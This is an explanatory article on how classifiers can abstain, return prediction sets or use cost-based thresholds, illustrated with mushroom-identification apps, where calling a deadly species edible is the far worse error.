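# When a classifier should decline to answer: abstention and prediction sets where mistaking a deadly species for a safe one is the far worse error

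## Mushroom identification and its two kinds of error

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. One example is a phone app that names a mushroom's species from a photograph. Most classifiers always give a single answer, but some methods let them decline to answer or offer several candidates when a single answer would be too risky. These methods matter most when one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, as in mushroom identification. A forager who mistakes an edible mushroom for a poisonous one and throws it away loses part of a meal, while one who mistakes a death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) for an edible species and eats it may need a liver transplant or die.

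### From photograph to name

An identification app passes a photograph's pixel values through a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings. Developers tune those settings on photographs labelled with the correct species. The usual design is a convolutional network, which learns visual features directly from the pixels, in layers. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Edible Mushroom Cultivation, Breeding, and Classification*, these networks detect cap shape, gill spacing, colour gradients and surface texture.

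The network outputs one score for each species on the app's list. The app typically turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%, sorts them and shows the top name. *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, in Australia's South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, described this last step as the point where the doubt disappears, because the app has a ranked list of probabilities but the user sees a single name. If the network gives 55% to an edible species, 40% to the death cap and 5% to everything else, the app shows the edible species, just as it would at 99%.

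The app can only choose among the species on its list, so it gives any other mushroom the name of a listed species. These lists have often been short. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* reports that in October 2021 Mushroom Identificator recognised 900 species of fungi and Mushrooms App recognised 210, and that each had more than a million downloads. The app also works from the image alone, whereas an experienced picker uses smell, texture, the season and whatever the mushroom is growing on.

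### Two errors, and the option of not answering

When a user treats the app's identification as advice about eating, two kinds of error matter. A *deadly miss* is a dangerous specimen that the app presents as edible, even if its poison would cause illness but not death. A *false alarm* is an edible specimen that the app presents as dangerous. Many misidentifications are neither, because confusing two edible species, or two lethal ones, doesn't change the advice about eating.

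*Abstention* is an output that gives no verdict on whether the specimen is edible or dangerous. The *answer rate* is the share of cases on which the app does not abstain, so an app that abstains on 30 of 100 photographs has an answer rate of 70%. Deadly misses and the answer rate have to be considered together, because an app that always abstained would never commit a deadly miss but would be useless.

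A *prediction set* is a list of candidate species built to contain the true one with a stated probability, say 95%. The user might get three names instead of one, and if one of them is the death cap, the user learns that the mushroom may be deadly, which a single name could have hidden. For the 95% to hold, developers need a *calibration set* of labelled examples that they keep out of training and use afterwards to set thresholds. They cannot reuse the training photographs, because a network usually does better on those than on new ones.

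Three families of methods build on these ideas. Cost-based decision thresholds use the relative harm of the two errors to set the probability of danger above which the app must not present a specimen as edible. Classifiers with a reject option can abstain when answering would be too unreliable or too harmful. Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to decide how many species a prediction set must include to contain the true one with a stated probability.

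### What the errors cost

The death cap and several of its relatives contain amatoxins, liver poisons that cooking does not destroy. These species account for more than 90% of mushroom-poisoning deaths worldwide and kill 10% to 20% of patients even with medical treatment, according to *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved no therapy for amatoxin poisoning.

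The timing of the illness makes a deadly misidentification hard to catch. Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues (2026) describe the course in *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning*. Patients feel nothing for eight to ten hours on average, then have vomiting and watery diarrhoea for up to two days. The symptoms then ease and the patient seems to be recovering, but the damage to the liver and kidneys gets worse until the organs fail. A forager who eats a small piece and waits an hour therefore cannot tell whether the app was right.

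Heavy rain in Northern California in the winter of 2025–26 brought up unusual numbers of death caps and western destroying angels (*Amanita ocreata*). The state's poison control system, which normally receives reports of fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year, received reports of 39 between 18 November and 17 March. Of these patients, 32 recovered, three needed liver transplants and four died. By 22 May the California Department of Public Health (2026) had counted 50 cases, with four deaths and four transplants.

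Brandecker and colleagues report that a 67-year-old man died after eating one large mushroom. They also describe a 29-year-old man who ate 20. An emergency department diagnosed gastroenteritis and sent him home, but he came back the next day and died four days later. One mistake can also poison several people, as it did a couple and their children, aged eight and six, who ate destroying angels from a regional park.

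Brandecker and colleagues attribute the poisonings to lookalikes, and many of the patients had earlier foraged similar mushrooms in other countries, so the outbreak is not evidence against apps. Even people with years of practice sometimes take these species for safe ones, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms*. The outbreak shows how harmful a misidentification can be, whether a person or an app makes it. But the case definition required a hospital stay and signs of liver injury, and milder cases probably went unreported. The 10% death rate therefore applies to people who were already seriously ill, not to everyone who ate a dangerous mushroom.

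In 2026 Global Times, citing China News Service, reported that a Chinese family had picked mushrooms resembling *Termitomyces*, a popular edible kind. To be safe, they checked the mushrooms with an identification app, which labelled them "non-toxic", and then cooked them. Both parents and their nine-year-old son fell ill. The boy felt somewhat better after vomiting and went to bed, but by the next day he was in intensive care with acute liver failure. He recovered after eight days in hospital.

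The head of intensive care at the Prague hospital IKEM told ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news service, that a patient had eaten a death cap because an app recommended it as edible. ČT24 gave no date for the case. It also reported that calls to the national poison line rose to 546 in September and October, from 326 in the same months a year earlier. That increase is little evidence about apps, because the count does not separate callers who had used one, and the line had recorded no serious death cap poisoning that season. General-purpose chatbots have also identified poisonous mushrooms as edible. In a Japanese case relayed by Minval Politika in *Нейросеть посоветовала японскому пенсионеру съесть ядовитые грибы*, a man of 70 was hospitalised with poisoning after following a chatbot's advice, but soon recovered.

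Such reports show that apps sometimes mistake deadly mushrooms for safe ones and that people act on these mistakes. They can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody records the photographs that the same apps identified correctly, or the poisonous mushrooms that users left in the ground after a correct warning. Measuring error rates requires tests on specimens whose identity is already certain.

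### How often the apps name the wrong species

Poison specialists in Australia had noticed more poisonings after apps identified toxic species as edible. In an early test, *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) tested three popular apps on photographs of 78 specimens that people had sent to the Victorian Poisons Information Centre and the Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria in 2020 and 2021. An expert mycologist confirmed each specimen's identity, and three researchers ran each app independently.

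The table gives the share of correct species names. Its last column is a calculation from those figures, explained below.

| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps | Highest possible deadly-miss rate among poisonous specimens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% | 56% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% | 70% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% | 60% |

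The ranking is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for Picture Mushroom's overall score runs from 0 to 100%, and the intervals for the other two apps are also wide. The apps may also have changed since 2021. These problems do not overturn the broad finding that all three apps named fewer than half of the specimens correctly, or the conclusion Hodgson and colleagues drew from it, that an app alone was not reliable enough to rule out exposure to a poisonous mushroom.

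A larger test, published in *npj Science of Food* in 2026, covered 12 identification tools and more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool failed to give the right name in almost 15% of cases, according to *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést*, on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. The worst was wrong more than nine times out of ten, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times, and one result identified a mushroom as an apple.

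In both accounts, the tools did worst on young mushrooms and on mushrooms partly hidden from view. In the Australian account, they also did badly in poor light and on specimens already cleaned for cooking. These conditions are ordinary for foragers. Young mushrooms are a particular problem because they have not yet developed many of the features that distinguish species. Developers' tests can produce much better results. The review of mushroom classification cited earlier describes a network that reached over 92% accuracy after training on 2,500 images, but such a score depends heavily on which species and photographs are in the test.

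### Why accuracy does not give the rate of deadly misses

All of these percentages measure *species accuracy*, the share of photographs that receive the right name. Species accuracy does not determine the *deadly-miss rate*, the share of dangerous specimens in the test that the app presents as edible.

Two apps can be equally accurate but have very different deadly-miss rates. In a test with 100 photographs, 10 of death caps and 90 of edible mushrooms, both could get 85 names right. If the first app's 15 errors all confuse one edible species with another, its deadly-miss rate is zero. If the second app gives edible names to all 10 death caps and makes five harmless mistakes among the rest, its deadly-miss rate is 100%. A third app might call every death cap a destroying angel. Those names would all be wrong, but they wouldn't lead anyone to eat a death cap, because destroying angels are also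 deadly.

The Australian figures at least give an upper limit on the deadly-miss rate. Picture Mushroom named 44% of the poisonous specimens correctly. Provided the app attaches the right warning to each correct name, its deadly-miss rate among the poisonous specimens was at most 56%. The true rate may have been far lower, because the 56% includes poisonous specimens that were given the name of another poisonous species and any that got no usable name. For death caps alone, the same calculation gives upper limits of 40% for Picture Mushroom, 33% for Mushroom Identificator and 73% for iNaturalist.

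Another result in the study could describe either kind of error. Hodgson and colleagues report that *Amanita phalloides*, the death cap, "was falsely identified" twice by Picture Mushroom and once by iNaturalist. iDNES.cz took this to mean that the apps had given death caps the wrong name, which would make the three cases possible deadly misses. The sentence can also mean that the apps had called other mushrooms death caps, which would be false alarms if those mushrooms were edible. The second reading fits the results better, because iNaturalist recognised only 27% of the death caps and so must have failed on several of them, not just one.

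The error rates reported for the 12 tools in the 2026 test combine poisonous and edible species, so they do not put a useful upper limit on how often a tool misidentifies deadly ones. An error rate of 15% on about 100 photographs means about 15 wrong names, which could include every deadly specimen in the test or none of them.

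## Choosing what to predict: a species name or safety to eat

A mushroom classifier is trained to identify the species in a photograph, but many of its users want to know whether they can eat the mushroom. The top Google searches associated with "mushroom identification" concern mushrooms as food, according to *Mushrooming Risk*, a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen. Apps usually connect the two questions with a lookup. They suggest one or more species, and the user then reads about them in the app or follows a link elsewhere, according to *Exploring the landscape of automated species identification apps*, Truong and Van der Wal's 2024 survey of 250 apps.

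Looking up whether a species is edible can mislead even when the species name is right. *Toxic Potential of Traditionally Consumed Mushroom Species* (Nieminen and Mustonen, 2020) cites a Polish study of 457 mushroom poisonings, 400 of which involved species that the literature treats as edible. Most of those cases were probably caused by something other than a poison peculiar to the species, such as bad storage or preparation. The species name also doesn't indicate whether a particular mushroom is rotten, or whether a puffball has grown too old to eat.

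### Species with conflicting labels

The software company Quesma ran into a harder problem when it tested AI models on mushroom photographs. It took its species from a list of mushrooms that Polish traders may sell and a Wikipedia list of deadly species, and *Tricholoma equestre*, the yellow knight, was on both. It is still item 11 on the Polish list, which appears in Dziennik Ustaw's *Obwieszczenie Ministra Zdrowia z dnia 13 lutego 2026 r* (2026).

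Europeans have eaten the yellow knight since the Middle Ages. In 2001 a French report described 12 people who developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, after eating it. Three died. *The Yellow Knight Fights Back* recounts how the report led France, Spain and Italy, among others, to condemn the species as poisonous. The victims had eaten large amounts on several consecutive days. *Study of biological activity of Tricholoma equestre fruiting bodies* (Muszyńska, Kała and colleagues, 2018) puts this at three meals of 100 to 400 grams each.

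The evidence that yellow knights are poisonous has gaps. Nobody has isolated a toxin that would explain the deaths. Mice fed the mushroom showed signs of muscle damage, but in one experiment the dose was equivalent to a person eating 0.67 to 1 kg a day for three days. Mice fed penny buns and chanterelles also showed similar changes in their blood. *The Yellow Knight Fights Back* defends the species as edible, while Muszyńska and colleagues advise against eating it. Nieminen and Mustonen think it very probable that mushrooms indistinguishable from the safe form have poisoned people, and note that telling members of the group apart requires genetic analysis. If they are right, the same name covers both safe and unsafe mushrooms, which can't be told apart in a photograph.

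Quesma also labels the brown roll-rim (*Paxillus involutus*) and the false morel (*Gyromitra esculenta*) as deadly, though people have long eaten both. The roll-rim was a common food in parts of central and eastern Europe until doctors found that repeated meals can set off an immune reaction that destroys red blood cells, sometimes in people who had eaten it for years without trouble. The false morel can kill if eaten raw, but Finnish cooks boil it more than once and throw away the water, which removes most of the poison. Finns also boil and eat the milk cap *Lactarius rufus*, and Finnish companies harvest it commercially, but North American sources class it as poisonous.

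The Polish list attaches conditions to some of its names. Traders may sell wild field mushrooms only once their gills have turned pink, and the sheathed woodtuft (*Kuehneromyces mutabilis*) only if it is cultivated or comes from abroad. Any fresh wild mushroom also needs a certificate from a qualified inspector. The regulation gives no reasons, but lookalikes are a likely one. Young field mushrooms resemble destroying angels, and the woodtuft resembles the deadly funeral bell (*Galerina marginata*). The models in Quesma's test gave the funeral bell the name of an edible species 23% of the time. An app that copies only "edible" from this list omits the conditions that protect buyers.

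Developers therefore have to decide what goes into the lookup table, which affects both the app's advice and its test results. Suppose a test has 20 photographs of each of 20 dangerous species, and an app names every yellow knight correctly but describes it as edible. If the testers count the yellow knight as dangerous, those 20 photographs alone add five percentage points to the deadly-miss rate. If they count it as edible, the same answers add nothing. *FungiTastic*, a large collection of Danish mushroom photographs by Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, records toxicity as a yes-or-no value and counts inedible species as poisonous. That is cautious, but a yes-or-no value cannot record "disputed" or "only after boiling". A third label would keep that information, and the app could still treat such species as dangerous when it gives advice, because wrongly reassuring someone is the worse mistake.

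### What the photograph leaves out

According to Public Citizen, a photograph of the top of a cap is almost never enough to identify a mushroom with any confidence. A careful forager also checks the underside and edge of the cap, the stem and its base, and whether the flesh changes colour when cut. Checking spore colour takes several hours, because the cap has to sit on paper until enough spores have fallen.

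Suppose an edible species and a deadly one look identical from above, and 70% of the mushrooms with this appearance are edible. A perfect model given only a photograph of the cap would output a 30% probability that the mushroom is deadly. Statisticians call this *aleatoric* uncertainty. More training data cannot reduce it, because the feature that distinguishes the two species isn't visible in that photograph, but a photograph of the stem base might show it.

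*Epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from scarce training data, needs a different remedy. In the FungiTastic training set, 2,427 species have fewer than five observations each. A network trained on four specimens of a species may be uncertain about a photograph even when it shows every important feature. More labelled specimens would help, but another picture of the same mushroom might not.

Either problem can produce a 70–30 split, so the probabilities alone are not enough to tell them apart. To decide whether to request another photograph, the app needs to check which parts of the mushroom are visible. Developers could train this check on the subset of about 68,000 FungiTastic images that have outlines of the cap, gills, pores, ring and stem. However, the stem base, which carries the sac that helps to identify a death cap, is not outlined separately. Sometimes the mushroom itself has lost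 the identifying feature. Young webcaps (*Cortinarius*) have a web of fibres under the cap that distinguishes them from edible blewits, but it disappears as they mature.

Extra photographs also help only if the software uses them. In 2018, the computer vision suggestion tool on the nature-recording service iNaturalist used only the first photo, according to a reply to a user's question in *Technical question on Computer Vision Suggestion Tool* (Cheatle, 2018).

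Even a certain identification applies only to the mushroom in the picture. A Public Citizen author once filled a basket with honey mushrooms, ate some, felt ill, and only then read that the deadly funeral bell can grow at the same time and place. The illness turned out to be indigestion and panic. If a basket holds 39 honey mushrooms and one funeral bell, and the forager photographs one at random, a perfect classifier will correctly answer "honey mushroom" 39 times out of 40. In those cases, the forager will still cook the funeral bell. Photographing ten of the mushrooms raises the chance of including the funeral bell to only one in four.

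### Retreating to a broader name

When a classifier is too uncertain to name a species, it can name a broader group instead of abstaining. *Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024), named after this approach, proposes a simple procedure called the climbing rule. The categories form a tree, with species at the bottom and genera, families and orders above them. Each group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of its species. The program starts at the most probable species and, if its probability is below a chosen threshold, moves up one level at a time until it reaches a group that meets the threshold. If it reaches the root at the top, which contains every species, it has in effect abstained.

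Take a photograph to which the network gives these probabilities:

- grisette (*Amanita vaginata*, edible): 45%
- death cap (*Amanita phalloides*, deadly): 30%
- false death cap (*Amanita citrina*, inedible): 15%
- edible species outside *Amanita*: 10%

With a threshold of 80%, the program rejects "grisette" and instead answers with the genus, *Amanita*, at 90%. That answer is probably correct, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to eat the mushroom.

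The two scores in Goren and colleagues' study do not measure this failure. The first counts an answer as correct if the true species lies anywhere beneath it in the hierarchy, and the second rewards specific answers. For a group of *n* species on a list of *N*, the second score is 1 − log *n* / log *N*, which equals 1 for a single species and 0 for the root. On a list of 1,000 species, a genus of ten scores two-thirds, whether all ten are edible or half of them are deadly.

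The climbing rule works well by these measures. Compared with all-or-nothing abstention, it reduced error, averaged over all levels of specificity, by about 15% across 1,115 image classifiers and by about 24% across six models trained on wildlife photographs. Higher accuracy still meant less specific answers. When Goren and colleagues set the threshold for 95% accuracy, the classifiers' average specificity score was 0.76, and at 99% it fell to 0.40. The rule is a real improvement for someone recording what grows in a wood, who may be content with a correct genus.

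Goren and colleagues motivate the method with a medical example that suits it better than mushrooms do. A model gives 33% to each of three malignant brain tumours. No single diagnosis passes the threshold, but the model can answer "malignant" with 99% confidence, and a doctor can act on that. This works because malignant tumours form a branch of the tree, whereas deadly mushrooms are scattered across it. The death cap and the funeral bell contain the same type of poison but belong to different genera, and the death cap's genus, *Amanita*, also includes the edible grisette and the prized Caesar's mushroom.

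Several other genera also contain both edible and deadly species. Polish law allows the sale of *Cortinarius caperatus*, but its relative *Cortinarius rubellus*, the deadly webcap, can destroy the kidneys before the victim notices anything wrong. The Polish list places the blewit and the aniseed funnel in the genus *Clitocybe*, which also contains the deadly fool's funnel. A correct genus can be worse than no answer here, because a forager who hopes to have found blewits may read "*Clitocybe*" as confirmation.

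Some dangerous confusions are between species in different genera, so naming only the genus would not prevent them. The models in Quesma's test gave the fool's funnel the name of an edible species 49% of the time. One such species was the miller, which belongs to a different genus, *Clitopilus*. A program that could not distinguish the two would have to answer with the order Agaricales, which contains both the supermarket button mushroom and the death cap.

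One fix is to give every broad name the warning for its most dangerous member. "*Amanita*" would then always come with a death cap warning, which would be a false alarm for people who had found a Caesar's mushroom. Rhode Island similarly treats the whole genus as too risky for commercial sale.

Another fix is to build a tree whose main branches are "edible" and "dangerous". In the example above, the edible branch has 55% of the probability and the dangerous branch has 45%, counting the inedible false death cap as dangerous. At a threshold of 80% the program abstains, which is sensible, but at 50% it answers "edible" despite a 30% chance of a death cap. The tree now matches the user's question, but using the same threshold for both branches still treats the two errors as equally bad.

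iNaturalist already suggests names broader than species. In the discussion of its *new computer vision model*, a staff member explained that the site adds up scores through the taxonomic tree to suggest a "common ancestor" of the likely species. According to iNaturalist's *Vision Model Updates*, a later model could also suggest groups above species directly, and identifications at the broadest levels then rose sharply.

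Prediction sets can also use broader names. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) presents one method that must answer with a group from the tree and another that relaxes this restriction and produces smaller sets. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that mixes specific and broad names in one list. On a collection of everyday images, this method shortened the average list from 11 entries to fewer than four, but raised the number of underlying categories the list covered from 11 to 86.

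In a small preference study, the researchers themselves served as the judges and could tell which method had produced each list. They chose the mixed lists over the ordinary ones in 71% of cases for images and 57% for text. For a photograph of a black widow spider, all of them preferred a broader heading to a list of similar categories, though someone deciding whether the spider was safe to handle might have preferred the list.

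### Choosing among the outputs

The table applies five possible outputs to the *Amanita* example.

| Output | Wording for the example | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Species | "Grisette" | The 30% chance that it is a death cap |
| Genus | "*Amanita*" | Whether it is edible or deadly |
| Verdict on eating | "Dangerous" | Which species it is, and how sure the app is |
| Failure to exclude | "Cannot rule out death cap" | How likely that is, and whether other dangers remain |
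| Request | "Photograph the whole stem, including the base" | Everything, until the user sends the picture |

Predicting whether a specimen is safe to eat comes closest to answering the question foragers ask. A developer can train a network directly on edible and dangerous labels, or keep the species network and add up the probabilities of the dangerous species. With the species network, a developer who revises a disputed edibility label only has to change the table that lists which species are dangerous. The species network also gives a name that an expert, or a doctor treating a poisoning, can check.

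The message "Cannot rule out death cap" warns the user without identifying the mushroom. But it is true whether the estimated probability of a death cap is 2% or 30%, so the developer must choose a cutoff for showing it. People may stop reading the warning if it appears on every white or greenish mushroom. But if it appears only sometimes, they may assume a mushroom without it is safe to eat, even though the app cannot warn about species missing from its list.

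Asking for another photograph makes sense when a visible feature would settle the question. For the example specimen, a photograph of the stem could show whether it has a ring, which death caps normally have and grisettes lack. Another photograph would not help with the yellow knight, because the dispute is over whether the species itself is safe to eat. If the new photograph doesn't resolve the doubt, the app should abstain and say that the mushroom is not cleared for eating.

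These outputs also combine well, as in "Probably an *Amanita*; death cap not ruled out; do not eat; photograph the whole stem." An app could also never call any mushroom edible. That would avoid explicitly reassuring the user, but someone who sees only the name "grisette" can quickly find out that people eat it.

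## Pricing the errors and deriving when to answer

An app's developer has to choose the level of danger that triggers any warning the app gives. The developer needs only three losses to work out that level: the harm from a deadly miss, the loss from a false alarm and the inconvenience of getting no answer. For each possible output, the developer multiplies the loss from each outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. The best output has the lowest total.

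The calculation needs one number from the network, the *danger probability*, written *p*. It is the total probability of all the dangerous species on the list. Suppose a forager photographs a white mushroom in a meadow and the network gives these probabilities:

- field mushroom (edible): 90%
- horse mushroom (edible): 3%
- destroying angel (deadly): 4%
- death cap (deadly): 3%

The danger probability is 4% plus 3%, so *p* = 0.07, even though the top name is an edible species at 90%.

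### The cost of each output

Let *M* be the cost of a deadly miss, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *c* the cost of an abstention. Correct answers have a cost of 0. The first three columns of the table form a *cost matrix*, which gives the cost of each output for each true class. The last column uses the illustrative values *M* = 100, *F* = 1 and *c* = 0.5.

| Output | If the mushroom is edible | If it is dangerous | Expected cost | Meadow mushroom |
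|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Edible" | 0 | *M* | *pM* | 7 |
| "Dangerous" | *F* | 0 | (1 − *p*)*F* | 0.93 |
| Abstain | *c* | *c* | *c* | 0.5 |

The meadow mushroom is probably edible, but answering "edible" has by far the highest expected loss, because a 7% chance of losing 100 outweighs a 93% chance of losing 1. Abstaining has the lowest expected loss. Elkan (2001) states the general principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if one class is true even when another is more probable. In Elkan's example, a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

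Comparing each answer with abstention gives two thresholds:

- "Edible" costs no more than abstaining when *pM* ≤ *c*, so the app should say "edible" if *p* ≤ *c*/*M*.
- "Dangerous" costs no more than abstaining when (1 − *p*)*F* ≤ *c*, so the app should say "dangerous" if *p* ≥ 1 − *c*/*F*.

The app should abstain between the two thresholds. With the example costs, it says "edible" up to *p* = 0.005 and "dangerous" from *p* = 0.5. The cost of a deadly miss, *M*, affects only the lower threshold. If *M* rises tenfold to 1,000, the app says "edible" only when *p* ≤ 0.0005 and abstains on the other mushrooms it used to call edible. It calls a mushroom dangerous exactly as often as before.

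There is a gap between the thresholds only when *c*/*M* < 1 − *c*/*F*, which rearranges to *c* < *MF*/(*M* + *F*). The right-hand side is the highest expected loss from a forced choice between "edible" and "dangerous" if the app always picks the answer with the lower expected loss. This maximum occurs where the two answers have equal expected loss, at *p* = *F*/(*M* + *F*). In the example, this is 1/101, or about 1%, and either answer then has an expected loss of about 0.99, so abstaining is never worthwhile if its loss is greater than that.

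An app that cannot abstain should use 1/101 as its only threshold, and would call the meadow mushroom dangerous. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, in the documentation for the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the default threshold for two classes as a probability of 0.5 and calls it "most likely not optimal". At that threshold the app would call the meadow mushroom edible.

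The same reasoning works when dangerous species differ in how much harm they cause. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any cost matrix, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected cost and abstain if that cost exceeds the cost of abstaining. If the 7% probability in the meadow mushroom example belonged to a species that causes only a stomach upset, with a cost of 5 instead of 100, "edible" would have an expected cost of 0.35, which is lower than the cost of abstaining.

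### Chow's rule and the top probability

The engineer C. K. Chow published the best-known rule for abstention in 1970, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives a modern statement of it. Every error has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of *c*, which is less than 0.5. The classifier abstains if its highest class probability is 1 − *c* or lower, and otherwise names the top class.

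This is the three-output rule with equal error costs. Setting *M* = *F* = 1 turns the thresholds into *c* and 1 − *c*, so the app answers only when one of the two verdicts is probable enough, and the required confidence is the same for both. Chow's framework also allowed unequal costs. In earlier work on machines that read printed characters, Chow (1957) assigned weights to various types of error, to rejection and to correct recognition.

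With *c* = 0.2, Chow's rule requires a top probability above 80%. The meadow mushroom passes at 90%, so the app answers "field mushroom". Applying the rule to the verdicts instead of the species names doesn't change the outcome, because "edible" then has 93%. In both cases the rule gives a 7% chance of death the same weight as a 7% chance of confusing two edible species.

A developer could keep *p* at or below 0.005 by requiring a top probability of at least 99.5%, but the app would then withhold many good answers. Suppose a second photograph gets 55% for field mushroom, 44.7% for horse mushroom and 0.3% for all deadly species together. Chow's rule for species names abstains at a threshold of either 80% or 99.5%, because neither edible species is probable enough. But the forager doesn't need to know which of the two it is. With the example losses, answering "edible" has an expected loss of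 0.3 and abstaining has a loss of 0.5, so the app should answer.

### Where the costs come from

Costs don't have to be in money. Elkan points out that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged. Only the ratios matter, so the developer has to decide how many edible mushrooms thrown away would be as bad as one deadly miss. In the example costs that number is 100, which is surely too low. Suppose one deadly miss in ten kills someone, and a death is as bad as throwing away a million edible mushrooms. Then *M* is at least 100,000, and with *c* = 0.5 the app may say "edible" only if *p* is at most five in a million. Few networks will have been tested on enough mushrooms to show that their probabilities are accurate at that level.

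If *M* is set to infinity, on the grounds that a life has no price, then *pM* is infinite for any *p* above zero, and the app may say "edible" only when *p* is exactly zero. The formula that usually turns a network's scores into probabilities gives every species on the list a probability above zero, so the app could call some mushrooms dangerous but could never call one edible. Anyone who eats wild mushrooms, even ones that an expert has checked, accepts a small risk of death and so acts as if *M* were finite.

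The cost of abstaining depends on what the user does next. *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers* (Tortorella, 2000) relates it to the cost of a new classification by another system, which for a forager could mean a trip to a local expert. *c* = 0.5 would then mean that the trip costs half as much as the mushroom is worth. If the forager has nobody to ask and throws the mushroom away, an abstention is no more useful than the answer "dangerous".

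Abstaining may also carry a greater loss when the mushroom is deadly, since some users will eat it anyway. *Support Vector Machines with a Reject Option* (Grandvalet, Rakotomamonjy and colleagues, 2008) allows for this with two abstention losses. Let *a* be the loss for an edible mushroom and *b* the loss for a dangerous one. The app should then say "edible" when the probability of danger is below *a*/(*M* − *b* + *a*) and "dangerous" when it is above (*F* − *a*)/(*F* − *a* + *b*). If one user in 50 eats the mushroom after an abstention, *b* is 100/50 = 2. With *a* = 0.5, the lower threshold barely moves, but the upper one falls from 0.5 to 0.2. An app whose abstentions some people ignore should therefore give more outright warnings.

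Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. The mushroom cost matrix does this, because *M* is an actual harm while *F* is a meal the forager missed. This makes total costs misleading when a developer compares two tests with different shares of edible mushrooms. It doesn't affect which output is best for a given photograph, because counting the meal as a benefit when it is eaten, rather than a loss when it is missed, would change the cost of all three outputs by the same amount.

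Costs differ between users too. In the table, the thresholds come from the formulas above and the costs are invented.

| User | *M* | *F* | *c* | "Edible" up to | "Dangerous" from | Meadow mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forager eating alone | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 50% | Abstain |
| Forager cooking for four | 400 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125% | 50% | Abstain |
| Forager with an expert next door | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 90% | Abstain |
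| Naturalist who only records species | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 80% | "Edible" |

The naturalist's losses are the ones assumed in Chow's rule, and they suit someone who will not eat the mushroom. All four people can use the same network, because only the thresholds change. But an app has no information about who is holding the phone unless the user supplies it. Without that information, the safe choice is to use the thresholds for the user with the most to lose.

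### Rules for developers who cannot name a cost

Sometimes nobody can specify these costs. Franc and colleagues note that an abstention cost is hard to state when its units differ from those of an error cost. For example, abstaining might take an hour of an expert's time, while an error might destroy someone's liver. According to Guan (2019), in *MOBA*, costs can also change after the developer has built them into a model. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) mentions the objection that assigning costs at all may be morally unacceptable.

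*Neyman-Pearson classification* replaces the costs with a cap on the worse error. The developer chooses the highest acceptable deadly-miss rate, then minimizes the false-alarm rate within that limit. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) uses the example of cancer diagnosis, where the cap might allow at most 5% of cancer patients to be wrongly told they are healthy.

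For mushrooms, the developer could run the network on 1,000 dangerous specimens in the calibration set and sort them by danger probability. With a cap of 1%, the developer would set the threshold just below the eleventh-lowest value, so that the app would call at most ten of the specimens edible. To guarantee the cap on new specimens, the developer would need a stricter threshold, because the true error rate may well exceed the cap even when the rate in the sample matches it (*Imbalanced classification*, 2020).

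The cap still implies how much worse one error is than the other. Suppose it gives a threshold of *p* = 0.02. Without abstention, the cost rule gives the same threshold when *F*/(*M* + *F*) = 0.02, which means that *M* is 49 times *F*. If the network's probabilities are accurate, the developer has in effect treated a deadly miss as equivalent to 49 false alarms. Working out this ratio is a useful check, because someone who finds a 1% cap reasonable may find 49 discarded mushrooms per poisoning much too few.

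Capping the rate of the worse error does not limit the false alarms. In one comparison in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, a classifier designed to keep the worse error below 5% made that error 3.8% of the time, but made the other error 76.1% of the time. A standard method had rates of 30.8% and 15.0%. A mushroom app with the first classifier's error rates would rarely call a deadly mushroom safe, but it would call about three-quarters of edible mushrooms dangerous.

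Abstention makes it possible to cap both errors. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, Rava and Gang (2026) set a limit for each error rate and minimise abstention subject to both. The best rule again abstains between two thresholds, which coincide if a single threshold can satisfy both limits. They tested their method on records used to predict whether offenders will reoffend, with both limits set at 25%. The ordinary Neyman-Pearson classifier usually met the limit on the first error but went well over 25% on the second. With abstention, both error rates were typically below 25%.

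Developers who set such limits have to decide whether abstentions count in the denominator. Suppose an app sees 100 death caps, abstains on 80, calls 18 dangerous and two edible. *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints* (Kalan, Deng and Hamidi, 2026) divides by all 100 and gets an error rate of 2%, which is the deadly-miss rate as defined earlier. Rava and Gang divide by the 20 that got an answer and get 10%. Developers can use their rate to spot an app that makes few errors only because it rarely answers. The 2% matters more for the forager's overall risk, provided that people don't eat mushrooms after an abstention.

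A looser rule caps the *selective risk*, which is the error rate or average cost among the cases the app answers, and lets the app answer as many cases as possible within that cap. As with species accuracy, a low error rate among those cases can hide deadly misses when dangerous mushrooms are rare. Using average cost instead of the error rate would reveal the problem, but it again requires a value for *M*.

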